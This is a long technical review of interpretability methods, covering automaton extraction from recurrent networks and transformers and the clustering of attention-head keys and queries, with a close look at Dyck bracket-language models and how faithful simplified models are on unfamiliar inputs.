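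Weiss and colleagues applied the same method to two-layer GRUs, one trained on each Tomita grammar, and recovered the correct automaton from all seven, in under two seconds each. A GRU can therefore learn grammar 5 in a form that an automaton captures, despite the failures on that grammar in the 2018 comparison. That comparison used different GRUs, so the result doesn't show whether the clustering or the training caused those failures.

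### Merging states from the bottom up

L* must be able to query the network at will, but Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, work from a fixed set of strings. They first build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for every prefix in the sample, each labelled with the network's output for that prefix. The tree reproduces the sample perfectly but doesn't generalise beyond it. They then merge pairs of states that have the same label and whose hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99). Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length. Finally, they minimise the automaton in the standard way.

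The threshold is reasonable because the units of a tanh network tend to saturate, or approach −1 or 1, as training continues. If all 100 units of a network were exactly −1 or 1, two different hidden states would have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, which is below the threshold, so they would never merge. Units in a real network only come close to these values, so this argument doesn't prove that the threshold is safe.

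Merrill and Tsilivis compared state merging with k-means using 20 clusters, on Elman networks trained on the Tomita grammars. Both methods were perfect on grammars 1 to 6. On grammar 7, state merging averaged 99.62% and found the exact automaton in three of five runs. K-means scored 57.35%, about the level of chance, and minimising its automaton left a single state. They found that the number of clusters had little effect on the results, but they don't explain why k-means failed on this grammar.

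The baseline, k-means, recovered grammar 5 perfectly from an Elman network, although it had failed completely with that design in 2018. The earlier failure therefore can't be due only to the Elman network's simple architecture, which Wang and colleagues had guessed limits what it can capture. Merrill and Tsilivis trained on 100,000 strings of length 100 and gave the network the correct verdict after every symbol, whereas Wang and colleagues used strings of at most 12 symbols for this grammar and gave a verdict only at the end. Whether clusters of hidden states correspond to an automaton seems to depend heavily on the training.

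The match also depends on when training stops. Merrill and Tsilivis' networks reached 100% accuracy within one or two passes through the data, but the number of states left after merging kept falling as training went on, apart from some sharp spikes. For grammar 6, Merrill and Tsilivis needed far fewer strings to extract the correct automaton after 20 passes than after two, although the network's accuracy was the same.

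### How the states merge during training

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed this process on streaming parity, which was also the drifting network's task. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to ten symbols. At regular points in training, they extracted an automaton by treating hidden vectors within a small distance of one another as the same state, so they did not have to choose a number of clusters.

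The automaton began with a few states and arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string, which amounts to memorising them. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they continued until every transition led back to an existing state. At that point the network's error dropped simultaneously for strings of all lengths, and it stayed near zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

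Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a simplified model of two nearby hidden states. Because the network's output varies smoothly with its hidden state, moving one state towards another that already gives the right answer reduces the error. If the two states call for the same output after every continuation in the training data, they merge when

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m}.$$

Here $m$ is the length of the shorter of the two strings that lead to the states, $n$ is the length of the shortest continuation, and $N$ is the number of continuations in the data. $G$ is the factor by which the untrained network shrinks distances at each step, and it is below 1 for small initial weights. $C$ is an unknown constant. States reached by longer strings therefore merge more easily, and merging requires enough data and small enough initial weights. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the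 two states in every pair had the same future outputs.

The model leaves out a good deal, including interactions among more than two states, but its main prediction held. As the researchers varied the amount of data and the size of the initial weights, networks switched abruptly from chance performance on long strings to perfect performance. Both kinds of network fit the training data, but the ones that performed perfectly yield a small automaton, while the ones at chance yield only a tree. Blair and Pollack had seen something similar when two of their irregular networks became regular with further training. States reached by short strings often fail to merge, so the learned automaton usually has redundant states. For parity it had many more than two states, which minimisation reduced to two.

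### Transducers for real words

All these languages are artificial, but Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) applied state clustering to real words in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. A finite-state transducer is an automaton that also writes output as it reads, for example turning "cat" into "cats". They wanted a fast program to replace the network, so they were free to adapt the network for extraction. They trained Elman networks to predict the output for each input symbol and penalised weights that could magnify small differences between hidden states.

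They then clustered the hidden states with k-means and took the most common transition for each cluster and symbol. If conflicting transitions from a cluster were frequent enough, they split the cluster with a classifier, an idea they took from Weiss and colleagues. They avoided gated networks because they thought a gated network's next state doesn't depend only on its current one. But it does in a GRU, and also in an LSTM if the memory cell counts as part of the state, so the difficulty with these networks must have another cause.

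For inflecting words, the transducers' accuracy on unseen examples ranged from 38% for Tagalog to 99% for Nyanja. In two of 22 languages, Cebuano and Tajik, they matched transducers that linguistics students had written by hand, which took about forty hours each. The best older learning algorithm beat them only in Swahili. Accuracy was much lower for converting spelling to pronunciation, between 6% and 60%. One reason is that a letter's sound can depend on the letters after it, as with the c in "cat" and "cent", and a network that processes words from left to right has not yet received those letters when it processes the c.

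A successful extraction could still be unwieldy. The Cebuano transducer had 280 states, while the handmade one had 30. The accuracies measure how useful the transducer is rather than how faithfully it describes the network, because they compare its output with the correct answers, as in the Tomita studies by Wang and colleagues.

### Transformers have no state to carry forward

Two 2024 papers applied the query method to transformers, where the first difficulty is defining a state. Every method above relies on a recurrent network computing its next state from only its current hidden state and the next symbol. In a transformer, the vector at a new position depends on the keys and values at all the positions it attends to. Two texts can end in identical vectors but have different keys and values at earlier positions, so the same next token may have different effects. The full set of keys and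 values can't be clustered directly as the state because it grows with every token, and clustering requires vectors of a fixed length.

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, studied models like BERT, in which every position attends to every other, so adding a token at the end also changes the vectors at earlier positions. The input to these models starts with a special marker, and the models classify the text from the marker's vector in the last layer. Zhang and colleagues use this vector as the state. They imagine feeding the model longer and longer prefixes and treat each change in the vector as a transition. They approximate these transitions with a recurrent layer, then extract a DFA from the approximation using the L* method of Weiss and colleagues.

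Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the transitions are more of a "simulation" than a depiction of what the transformer does. They count an extraction as a success if the transformer, the recurrent approximation and the DFA classify a set of strings alike. Errors can add up over the two approximations, so 95% agreement at each step guarantees only 90% agreement between the transformer and the DFA. Even perfect agreement would show only that the transformer's classifications match those of a finite automaton, not that the transformer works through the automaton's states one by one.

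The other paper, Adriaensen and Maene's *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, used an extension of L* to recover Moore machines, which are automata with an output attached to each state. L* can define a state by its row of verdicts, without using any vector from inside the model. The extracted machines also helped explain some failures, in which the transformer misread the symbols that determine the state because its attention had saturated. Ginn and colleagues describe the two attempts' success as mixed, and add that it is unclear whether transformers can learn regular languages robustly.

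Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo a fixed number and counted distinct states as they had for the recurrent network. The hidden vectors showed no clear merging, but the number of states in the attention matrix rose and then fell, much as it had in the recurrent network. This result comes from one small model on one task, but it suggests that discrete cases may be easier to find in a transformer's attention than in its hidden vectors.

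### A transition function and an attention relation

Clusters of keys and queries describe something different from clusters of hidden states. With $H$ as the set of hidden-state clusters and $\Sigma$ as the set of symbols, an extracted automaton has a transition function

$$\delta: H \times \Sigma \to H.$$

Its output is again a cluster, so one can apply it to the next symbol and continue through a string of any length. With $A$ as the set of query clusters and $B$ as the set of key clusters, the table for an attention head is a function

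$$T: A \times B \to \mathbb{R}.$$

It takes a query position and a key position and gives the score between them. The score is a number, so it can't be fed back in as input.

If a cluster of hidden states is too coarse, conflicting transitions may reveal the problem. Weiss and colleagues and Ginn and colleagues both use such conflicts to decide where to split clusters. A table for an attention head never contains such conflicts, because each pair of centroids has exactly one dot product. The table is complete and consistent even when a cluster combines keys that the head scores very differently. Detecting this error requires comparing the table's scores, or the simplified model's output, with the original.

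## Clustering keys and queries to read an attention head

Researchers were building tables of query and key clusters by 2019, two years after the transformer appeared. *SANVis* (Park, Na and colleagues, 2019) presents interactive displays for translation models, including HeadLens, which covers one attention head at a time.

### The HeadLens view

HeadLens works as follows:

1. Run the model on every sentence in a validation set, and store the head's query and key for each word.
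2. Cluster the queries and the keys separately with k-means++, using 16 clusters for each.
3. Take the dot product of every query centroid with every key centroid, and show the 256 results as a heatmap, with high values in red and low ones in blue.
4. Beside each cluster, show the parts of speech of its words and their positions in their sentences.
5. When the user clicks a cell, display the most frequent words in its query cluster and its key cluster.

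Park and colleagues chose 16 clusters by the elbow method, which usually means plotting the k-means error $\varphi$ against the number of clusters and picking the number where the curve flattens.

Park and colleagues tried HeadLens on a transformer they had trained to translate TED lectures from English to French. In one head, a red cell linked a query cluster of mostly auxiliary verbs, such as "is" and "are", to a key cluster of mostly nouns, such as "world" and "life". They concluded that the head had captured the relationship between nouns and auxiliary verbs.

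Their other example is a head whose queries come from the French words produced so far and whose keys come from the English sentence. A query cluster of mostly pronouns, including "nous" and "vous", scored highly with a key cluster of mostly verbs. They took this to mean that after a subject pronoun, the model attends to the English verb it has to translate next. That is plausible, but each French word also tended to attend to English words at a similar place in the sentence. An English verb usually follows its subject pronoun, so position could account for part of the match.

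HeadLens displays the clusters but doesn't run the model with centroids in place of the original vectors, so it doesn't measure how much of the head's attention pattern the 256 numbers preserve.

### Queries and keys in one space

*AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots individual queries and keys together and leaves the viewer to identify groups by eye. Each head's plot contains about 10,000 points from 200 sentences, with each vector reduced from 64 dimensions to two or three. The tool shows all 144 heads of a model side by side. In the language model BERT, spiral-shaped plots came from heads that attend to the next word, and plots with heavy overlap between queries and keys came from heads that attend to the same word.

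Such a plot is useful only if a query lies close to the keys it scores highly. Yeh and colleagues improved this match with two changes that don't alter the attention pattern. They added the same vector $v$ to every key to centre the keys and queries on the same point. This adds $q \cdot v$ to all the scores of a query $q$, which doesn't change the softmax output. They also multiplied every query by a number $c$ and divided every key by $c$, which leaves each dot product unchanged. They chose $c$ to make distance follow the dot product as closely as possible.

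The rank correlation between cosine distance and dot product averaged −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would be ideal. Before rescaling, GPT-2's queries were shorter than its keys by 4.59 on average, while the average difference in BERT was 0.41.

The shift also affects how to read HeadLens. Adding the same vector to every key can turn a whole row of the heatmap red without changing the head's behaviour, so a red cell is informative only in comparison with other cells in its row. Subtracting each row's average before colouring the cells would remove the problem.

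One researcher Yeh and colleagues interviewed asked how to know whether to trust the plots, since reducing 64 dimensions to two distorts distances. K-means avoids that distortion because it works in the full space. But with both tools, the user has to guess which property of the words the head relies on.

### Balanced brackets

Friedman and colleagues reduced the guesswork by studying a language for which a correct way to attend was already known. A Dyck language consists of all strings of properly nested brackets of one or more types, such as "[()]" but not "([)]". The depth at a position is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, up to and including that position. In the string "([]{()})", the depths are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.

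Some illustrations, including one by Friedman and colleagues, give a closing bracket the same depth as its matching opening bracket. The matching rule below requires the running count instead.

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, introduced Dyck-(k, m), the version of the Dyck language with k bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of m. They wanted a simple model of nesting in natural language, where clauses are rarely nested more than three deep. Dyck languages also matter in formal language theory because every context-free language can be derived from one. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a circuit for nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language, which it describes as the first known case.

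With the depth limit, a DFA can recognise the language, but it needs a separate state for every possible list of unclosed brackets. With 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10, there are

$$1 + 20 + 20^2 + \cdots + 20^{10} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{13}$$

such lists, far too many for the extraction methods used on recurrent networks. A transformer can attend to any earlier bracket, so a head only has to find the right one and copy its type. A table of 16 query clusters by 16 key clusters might be enough to describe the search.

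### A transformer algorithm written by hand

To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. Yao, Peng and colleagues designed a two-layer transformer that does this (*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, 2021).

The first layer counts depth. One head attends equally to every position so far, with a value of +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. Its output at position $i$ is the average $d_i/i$, where $d_i$ is the depth. The feed-forward network then converts the average into a vector $u_i$ of length 1 that points in a different direction for each depth.

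The second layer matches depths. With $D$ as the maximum depth, $n$ as the length of the input, and $o_j$ equal to 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = 20D^2\,(u_i \cdot u_j) + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n}.$$

A key at the wrong depth loses more than 2 points, a closing bracket gets 2 points fewer than an opening one, and position adds at most 1. The latest opening bracket at the query's depth therefore always scores highest. That bracket must still be open, because closing it would have lowered the depth below the query's, and only a later opening bracket could have restored it.

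Take the string ([]{()}) again, with $D = 10$, and suppose the model has read the first six brackets. The depth is now 2, and the next bracket should close the curly one.

| Position | Bracket | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1990.7 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 2002.25 |
| 3 | ] | 1 | 1989.0 |
| 4 | { | 2 | 2002.5 |
| 5 | ( | 3 | 1987.2 |
| 6 | ) | 2 | 2000.75 |

The curly bracket scores highest, but only a quarter of a point above the square one. Softmax would give it about 51% of the weight, so Yao and colleagues use hard attention for this head, which gives all the weight to the top-scoring key. Trained transformers can come close to this. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) had found attention patterns that fit a recogniser of this kind.

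### The trained model and its sixteen cases

Friedman and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10). Its vectors, including keys and queries, have 32 numbers each, the smallest size they tried at which the model consistently exceeded 99% accuracy on held-out strings. The model adds a learned position vector to each bracket's vector. They trained it for 100,000 steps, with 128 strings per step, and repeated the training from three random starts.

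The 200,000 training strings and the measure of accuracy follow *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Accuracy is the share of closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners for which the model ranks the correct type above the other closing brackets. The trained models got every such bracket right on held-out strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. Later in training they became nearly perfect on new patterns too, a delay that Murty and colleagues had observed in larger models.

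The trained model resembles the handwritten algorithm. Its first head attends broadly, with extra weight on the marker at the start of the string. The values of opening and closing brackets lie on opposite sides of the vector space. These values also encode position and bracket type, which counting depth doesn't require. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the model may also use another algorithm. The second head attends mostly to the most recent unclosed bracket.

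To explain the second head, they clustered its keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences into 16 clusters each. For each query cluster, they plotted how often each depth occurs, and did the same for the key cluster with the nearest centroid. The clusters separated the queries largely by depth, and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth. This gives a readable list of cases in which queries at each depth match keys at the same depth, as in the handwritten algorithm.

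The match was cleaner at some depths than at others. Two of the query clusters suggested that the head might confuse depths that differ by two. This error makes sense because each bracket changes the depth by one, so a query and the bracket it needs are always both at even depths or both at odd depths. The model encodes this distinction prominently, with even and odd depths having opposite signs along one of the main directions in its keys and queries. This makes neighbouring depths easy to tell apart and depths that differ by two harder.

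The list covers only 16 of the 256 possible pairs of clusters. Some key clusters appear twice, so at least one doesn't appear at all. The list also doesn't show how far each chosen key cluster is ahead of the next best. It gives only depths, although the head has to tell an opening bracket from a closing one at the same depth.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the cases also don't explain how the head picks the most recent bracket at the right depth. In the example above, suppose the square and curly brackets fell into the same key cluster. Both would then score 2002.375 and receive equal weight, so the model could not determine whether to close a curly bracket or a square one. The trained model seems to encode depth in the direction of its vectors and position in their length, with later positions having longer vectors. A longer key in the query's direction gets a higher score. But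 a centroid has only one length, so when a cluster mixes early and late keys, recent brackets no longer score higher.

### Nearest keys and highest-scoring keys

Pairing clusters by distance introduces another problem, because the head ranks keys by dot product. The two are related by

$$\lVert q - k \rVert^2 = \lVert q \rVert^2 + \lVert k \rVert^2 - 2\,q \cdot k.$$

For a given query, $\lVert q \rVert^2$ is the same for every key, so if all keys have the same length, the nearest key has the highest score. In this model, later keys are longer, so ranking by distance penalizes the recent keys that should receive more attention.

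A made-up example shows how the pairing can go wrong. Key A points in the same direction as the query, as a late bracket at the right depth would, and key B points elsewhere. The second row doubles the query and halves the keys, which leaves the scores unchanged.

| Query | Key A | Key B | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (10, 0) | (3, 3) | 6.0 | 3.2 | 40 | 12 |
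| (8, 0) | (5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40 | 12 |

In the first row, the nearest key is B, although the head would attend almost entirely to A. In the second row, the nearest key is A. The head attends identically in both rows, so the pairing depends partly on a scale that has no effect on attention.

So the apparent confusion between depths two apart could come from the head or from how the figure pairs clusters. Even where the figure pairs clusters of matching depth, a key cluster at another depth could have a higher score. Calculating all 256 dot products, as HeadLens does, would show which key clusters score highest. The problem affects only the figure, because the clustered model that Friedman and colleagues ran to test faithfulness still computes its scores with dot products.

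### How the number of clusters and the sample shape the cases

Depths run from 0 to 10, so with fewer than 11 clusters, some depths must share a cluster. Even 16 clusters are too few to give each kind of key its own, because keys differ in more than depth. Opening brackets occur at depths 1 to 10 and closing brackets at depths 0 to 9, which makes 20 kinds of key without counting differences in position.

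For this task, a good set of key clusters would have one cluster for the opening brackets at each depth, one for all closing brackets, which the head should ignore, and one for the start marker. That makes 12 clusters and leaves four to separate early positions from late ones. K-means uses only distances, so nothing in the method favors this arrangement. It may split closing brackets by depth, which is useless here, while merging opening brackets that the head must distinguish.

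Every vector counts equally towards $\varphi$, so common kinds of input have more influence on where the centroids go. Friedman and colleagues generated their strings with a rule from Hewitt and colleagues. At depth 0, the string is equally likely to end or to open a bracket. At the maximum depth of 10, it must close one, and at depths in between, it is equally likely to open or close one. Ignoring the 512-token length limit, depths 0 to 9 occur equally often under this rule, and depth 10 occurs half as often. Strings with mostly shallow nesting would pull more of the clusters towards shallow depths.

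The training strings also contain nothing deeper than 10, so a key at depth 11 must join a cluster that formed without any keys at that depth. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the clusters might be more faithful if they were fitted to data that included greater depths.

Natural text has similar effects. "World" and "life" may be prominent in HeadLens partly because the sentences came from TED lectures. Yeh and colleagues found that most of their plots looked alike across language datasets, but some later heads in BERT formed a layered pattern only on a dataset of sentence pairs. Those heads seemed to detect the boundary between the two sentences, which single sentences would not have revealed.

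One safeguard is to repeat the clustering and compare the results. Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) did this in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, where they used k-means to sort whole attention heads into types by how far away they attend. They described each of 384 heads by 21 numbers, averaged over 1,000 text samples, and clustered the heads ten times. More than 95% of the heads clustered stably. For keys and queries, one could refit the clusters from new starting centres or on another 1,000 sequences and check whether the same depth cases return.

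Even stable cases may hold for only one trained network. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on a smaller Dyck language, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not attend mainly to the last unclosed bracket. On one test string, the average squared difference between the attention patterns of networks with different random initializations was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

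Wen and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can generate a Dyck language with uniform attention in its second layer. Matched brackets can make opposite contributions to the head's output, which cancel out. The total then depends only on the unclosed brackets, and the feed-forward network can compute the last unclosed bracket from it. Networks they trained with all attention scores fixed at zero exceeded 99% accuracy. The table for such a head would contain only zeros, because the values and the feed-forward network do the bracket matching.

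## What the clustered model gets wrong on unfamiliar inputs

A table of query and key clusters describes the clustered model exactly, but it describes the original only as well as the two models match. The match may get worse on inputs unlike those that produced the clusters. Some of this follows from algebra. Friedman and colleagues investigated the rest by running the clustered model in place of the original and comparing their behaviour.

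### How far a rounding error spreads

Let $\hat q$ and $\hat k$ be the centroids that replace a query $q$ and a key $k$. Adding and subtracting $q \cdot \hat k$ splits the error in the score into two parts:

$$q \cdot k - \hat q \cdot \hat k = q \cdot (k - \hat k) + (q - \hat q) \cdot \hat k.$$

The size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so

$$|q \cdot k - \hat q \cdot \hat k| \le \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert k - \hat k \rVert + \lVert \hat k \rVert \, \lVert q - \hat q \rVert.$$

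A long query magnifies errors in the keys, and a long key magnifies errors in the queries. The bound describes the worst case. If a key's error points in a random direction relative to the query, its typical effect in 32 dimensions is smaller than the bound by a factor of about $\sqrt{32}$, or 5.7.

Now suppose that no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$. The exponential of each score changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ in either direction, and so does the sum that softmax divides by. At worst the two changes compound, so a weight $A_{ij}$ and its replacement $\hat A_{ij}$ satisfy

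$$e^{-2\varepsilon} A_{ij} \le \hat A_{ij} \le e^{2\varepsilon} A_{ij}.$$

In the earlier example with three keys and the query (0, 5), merging two keys changed each of their scores by 1, so no weight could change by more than a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. The largest change was from 0.090 to 0.333, a factor of 3.7.

The bound depends on the largest error, whereas k-means minimises an average. Because the dot product is linear in each vector, the scores of all pairs of a query from one cluster and a key from another average exactly to the dot product of the two centroids. The errors behind each entry of the table therefore cancel out over the sample. They need not cancel for a head, which has to rank the particular keys in one sequence. The order of two keys is guaranteed only if their scores differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. In the worked example of the handwritten bracket algorithm, the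 correct bracket led by 0.25 among scores of about 2,000. To guarantee that lead, every score would have to be right to within 0.125, or about 0.006%.

Errors are also more likely to matter in longer sequences. Suppose each wrong key has a one-in-a-thousand chance of overtaking the right one, independently of the others. With 20 wrong keys, at least one overtakes it about 2% of the time, and with 200, about 18%. On unfamiliar inputs, the errors also may not cancel, because cancellation holds only for the vectors that defined the centroids. New keys may all lie on the same side of their centroid, and their errors then push the scores in the same direction.

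### Running the copy in place of the original

Friedman and colleagues simplified only the second-layer head of their bracket model, the one used to find the most recent unclosed bracket. They then compared the simplified model with the original on two measures.

The first, Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two attention patterns differ. For one query with original weights $A_j$ and simplified weights $\hat A_j$, let $M_j$ be the average of the two. Then

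$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j A_j \log\frac{A_j}{M_j} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \hat A_j \log\frac{\hat A_j}{M_j}.$$

The divergence is zero for identical attention patterns and reaches $\log 2$, about 0.69, for patterns that put their weight on entirely different positions. In the example with three keys, merging keys produces a divergence of about 0.005 for the query (2, 0) and 0.07 for the query (0, 5).

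The other measure, the same-prediction rate, is the share of cases in which both models give the same final answer. It shows whether a change in attention affects the output. It doesn't measure accuracy, because two models that are each right 75% of the time might agree on only half of their answers.

Each test set had 20,000 strings:

| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original model |
|---|---|---|
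| Seen structures | Types of bracket | Perfect |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 tokens | Pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen structures, over 32 tokens | Pattern of opening and closing | Nearly perfect |
| Unseen depths | Nesting beyond 10 levels | About 75% |

The clustered model matched the original fairly well on both measures for seen structures, but less well for unseen structures and unseen depths. This gap was consistent across models trained from three random starts. Friedman and colleagues plot the clustering scores but don't list them.

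Seen structures are the exception among new strings, although the labels make them look like the ordinary case. Long structures almost never recur by chance. Fourteen pairs of brackets can nest in 2,674,440 ways if there is no depth limit, and each further pair multiplies the number by nearly four. The longest string in the seen set therefore had only 30 tokens, and the set's strings were generally much shorter than those in the training data. Friedman and colleagues also drew a random sample from the training distribution, excluding only exact copies of training strings. Almost all of these strings had unseen structures, and the results on them were nearly identical to those on the long unseen set. So the clustered model was already less faithful on ordinary new strings from the training distribution.

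### Keeping a few directions instead of a few clusters

Friedman and colleagues ran the same tests on a second simplification, based on the singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD finds perpendicular directions for a set of vectors and ranks them by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. They applied it to the pooled keys and queries from their 1,000 training strings, kept the highest-ranked directions, and discarded the part of every key and query outside them.

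Errors behave differently under this method. If $q_\perp$ and $k_\perp$ are the discarded parts, they are perpendicular to everything that remains, so the score changes by exactly

$$q \cdot k - \hat q \cdot \hat k = q_\perp \cdot k_\perp.$$

With SVD, a large discarded part of a key does no harm unless the query has a matching discarded part, whereas clustering multiplies any error in a key by the whole query. But SVD's projected vectors still vary continuously, so they don't yield a finite table, which is a drawback for explanation.

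The projected model, which kept four of the 32 dimensions, agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for seen structures. It deviated considerably on unseen structures, where the original remained almost perfect. Someone who tested only on seen structures would have concluded that the head needs only four dimensions, and would have predicted failures that the real model doesn't make.

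### The right parity at the wrong depth

Friedman and colleagues compared the positions that received the most attention in the original and simplified models on unseen structures of up to 32 tokens. The simplified models generally attended most to an earlier bracket than the original did, and the two positions tended to be an even number of tokens apart.

The simplified head still separated odd depths from even ones because the keys and queries encode that distinction prominently. Both methods preserve large variation and blur smaller differences, such as the one between depths 4 and 6. With clusters, the preference for earlier brackets may partly be an artefact, because keys in the same cluster receive exactly the same score and software that searches for the largest score often returns the first one it finds.

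Friedman and colleagues compared the original model with a version reduced to eight dimensions. At depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range, the original often succeeded where the reduced model failed. When the models gave wrong answers at shallower depths, both tended to attend to brackets two levels too deep or too shallow. The original therefore does confuse depths that differ by two, which is consistent with the case table. Beyond depth 10, the two models' errors diverged. In a second training run, the reduced model more often chose brackets four levels too shallow once the query's depth exceeded 15.

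The reduced model thus accounts for some of the original's mistakes on familiar inputs but not for those on unfamiliar ones. One possible reason is that the original separates deeper keys along directions that SVD would have discarded because shallower keys hardly vary along them. Plots suggest this, since the deeper keys lie roughly where one would expect from the shallower ones but closer together.

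### One-hot attention errs in the other direction

A third simplification, one-hot attention, needs no sample of data. It puts all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring key, as the handwritten algorithm does. It was a faithful replacement on every test set except unseen depths, where it did slightly better than the original, especially at the greatest depths and where the original's highest-scoring key was already the correct one.

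In those cases the original model ranks the keys correctly but spreads its attention too widely. If the correct key scores 5 points higher than every other key, it gets 88% of the weight against 20 competitors but only 43% against 200. One-hot attention would give it all the weight in both cases, hiding the problem.

The one-hot model overestimates how well the original handles new strings, while the clustered and projected models underestimate it. The one-hot model gets more answers right than the original, but it is still a misleading description because someone relying on it would expect the original to succeed where it fails. Automata extracted from some recurrent networks were likewise more accurate than the networks themselves.

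### Commands and computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the clustering and SVD tests on SCAN, a dataset of simple instructions. Given "turn thrice", the model must produce "TURN TURN TURN". In one test, "Add jump", the training data contain "jump" only as an isolated word, and the model must then handle it in longer instructions. In the other, on length, the model is trained on sequences of up to 26 tokens and tested on sequences of 26 to 40.

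Neither method produced a noticeable gap on "Add jump", where the original model was about 99% accurate, but both produced a small, consistent gap on length, where it was about 60% accurate. This makes sense if a model that generalises well represents "jump" much like other verbs, as earlier research on SCAN had found. A new combination of words then produces keys that belong in an existing cluster. Depth and length are quantities, and a greater depth or length may produce keys that fall outside every cluster. The small size of the length gap is hard to interpret because Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and averaged the results over all 24. A large effect in one important head would almost disappear in that average.

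For computer code, Friedman and colleagues tested only SVD. They trained character-level models, each with four layers and four heads per layer, on about 200,000 Java functions nested at most three deep. They simplified each head separately and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on predictions the original got right. Agreement was higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and it did not drop noticeably on more deeply nested Java functions. They suggest that in code written by people, other parts of the context help identify the right bracket, so the model depends less on exact matching.

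The gap was small for whitespace and Java keywords and larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head stood out because, with 16 of its 64 dimensions left, its agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. It resembles an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and helps copy what came next. Such a head has to distinguish one name from many others. Nobody ran the clustering test on this head, but a small codebook would probably do badly because the head couldn't tell apart names whose keys share a cluster.

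The comparison also counts only the original model's correct predictions. The simplified models agreed with it less overall when it was wrong, so they were a poorer guide to its mistakes, which are often what an investigator wants to explain.

### Narrow data or weak features

The first of Friedman and colleagues' two explanations for the gaps is that the sample used for simplifying was too narrow. This is convincing for unseen depths, which the sample didn't contain. It is less convincing for unseen structures, because the clusters came from training strings and the random sample from the same distribution also showed the larger errors.

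The second explanation is that simplification discards features that are important but weakly represented. A feature that is rare in training or hard to compute may account for little of the variation between vectors, even though the model needs it for difficult cases. This is consistent with simplification losing depth but preserving parity, and it would apply even to a perfectly representative sample.

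The two explanations call for different remedies. More varied data would address the first. *Coarse Semantic Blocks* goes to the extreme in this respect: *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026), a method for speeding up attention, clusters the keys afresh for every prompt. The clusters then always suit the current input, but a new table for each prompt would explain little about the head in general. For the second problem, one could change what k-means counts as close. Averaged over the sampled queries, the squared error that a centroid causes in the score is

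$$(k - \hat k)^T C \, (k - \hat k), \qquad C = \text{average of } q\,q^T.$$

Minimising this would separate keys that the queries distinguish, even when the keys are close together. But it would still neglect distinctions that matter only to rare queries, so a test on unfamiliar inputs would still be needed.

Both explanations come from small models with one component simplified at a time. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that simplifying a whole circuit, a group of components that work together, could cause larger gaps. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how quickly guarantees weaken when errors combine. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer models to output the largest of four numbers, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. In each model, a single direction dominated the query-key scores, about 620 times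 as strong as the next. Keeping only that direction lowered the accuracy they could prove with a short argument from 70.2% to 67.5%. The scores come from multiplying several matrices. But when they simplified these matrices one by one and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof gave no useful guarantee.

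### Predicting new behaviour without a faithful copy

An explanation might predict a model's behaviour on new inputs without being good enough to replace the model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this on 270 small transformers that judged whether strings of one type of bracket were valid. The training strings fit two rules: a string is valid if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only if the brackets are also properly nested. The models saw no strings in training that distinguish the two rules, such as "())(".

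Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention on familiar strings distinguished positions where the string up to that point had too many closing brackets. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings, but disabling the heads showed that some had been suppressing that rule. The attention pattern was therefore a useful sign of what a model had learned, even when it did not explain well how the model applied the rule.

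This is encouraging for anyone who interprets attention heads, but it is a coarser prediction than Friedman and colleagues tested. It covers which rule a model is likely to follow, based on a large population of similar models, but not which answer a particular model will give to a particular string.

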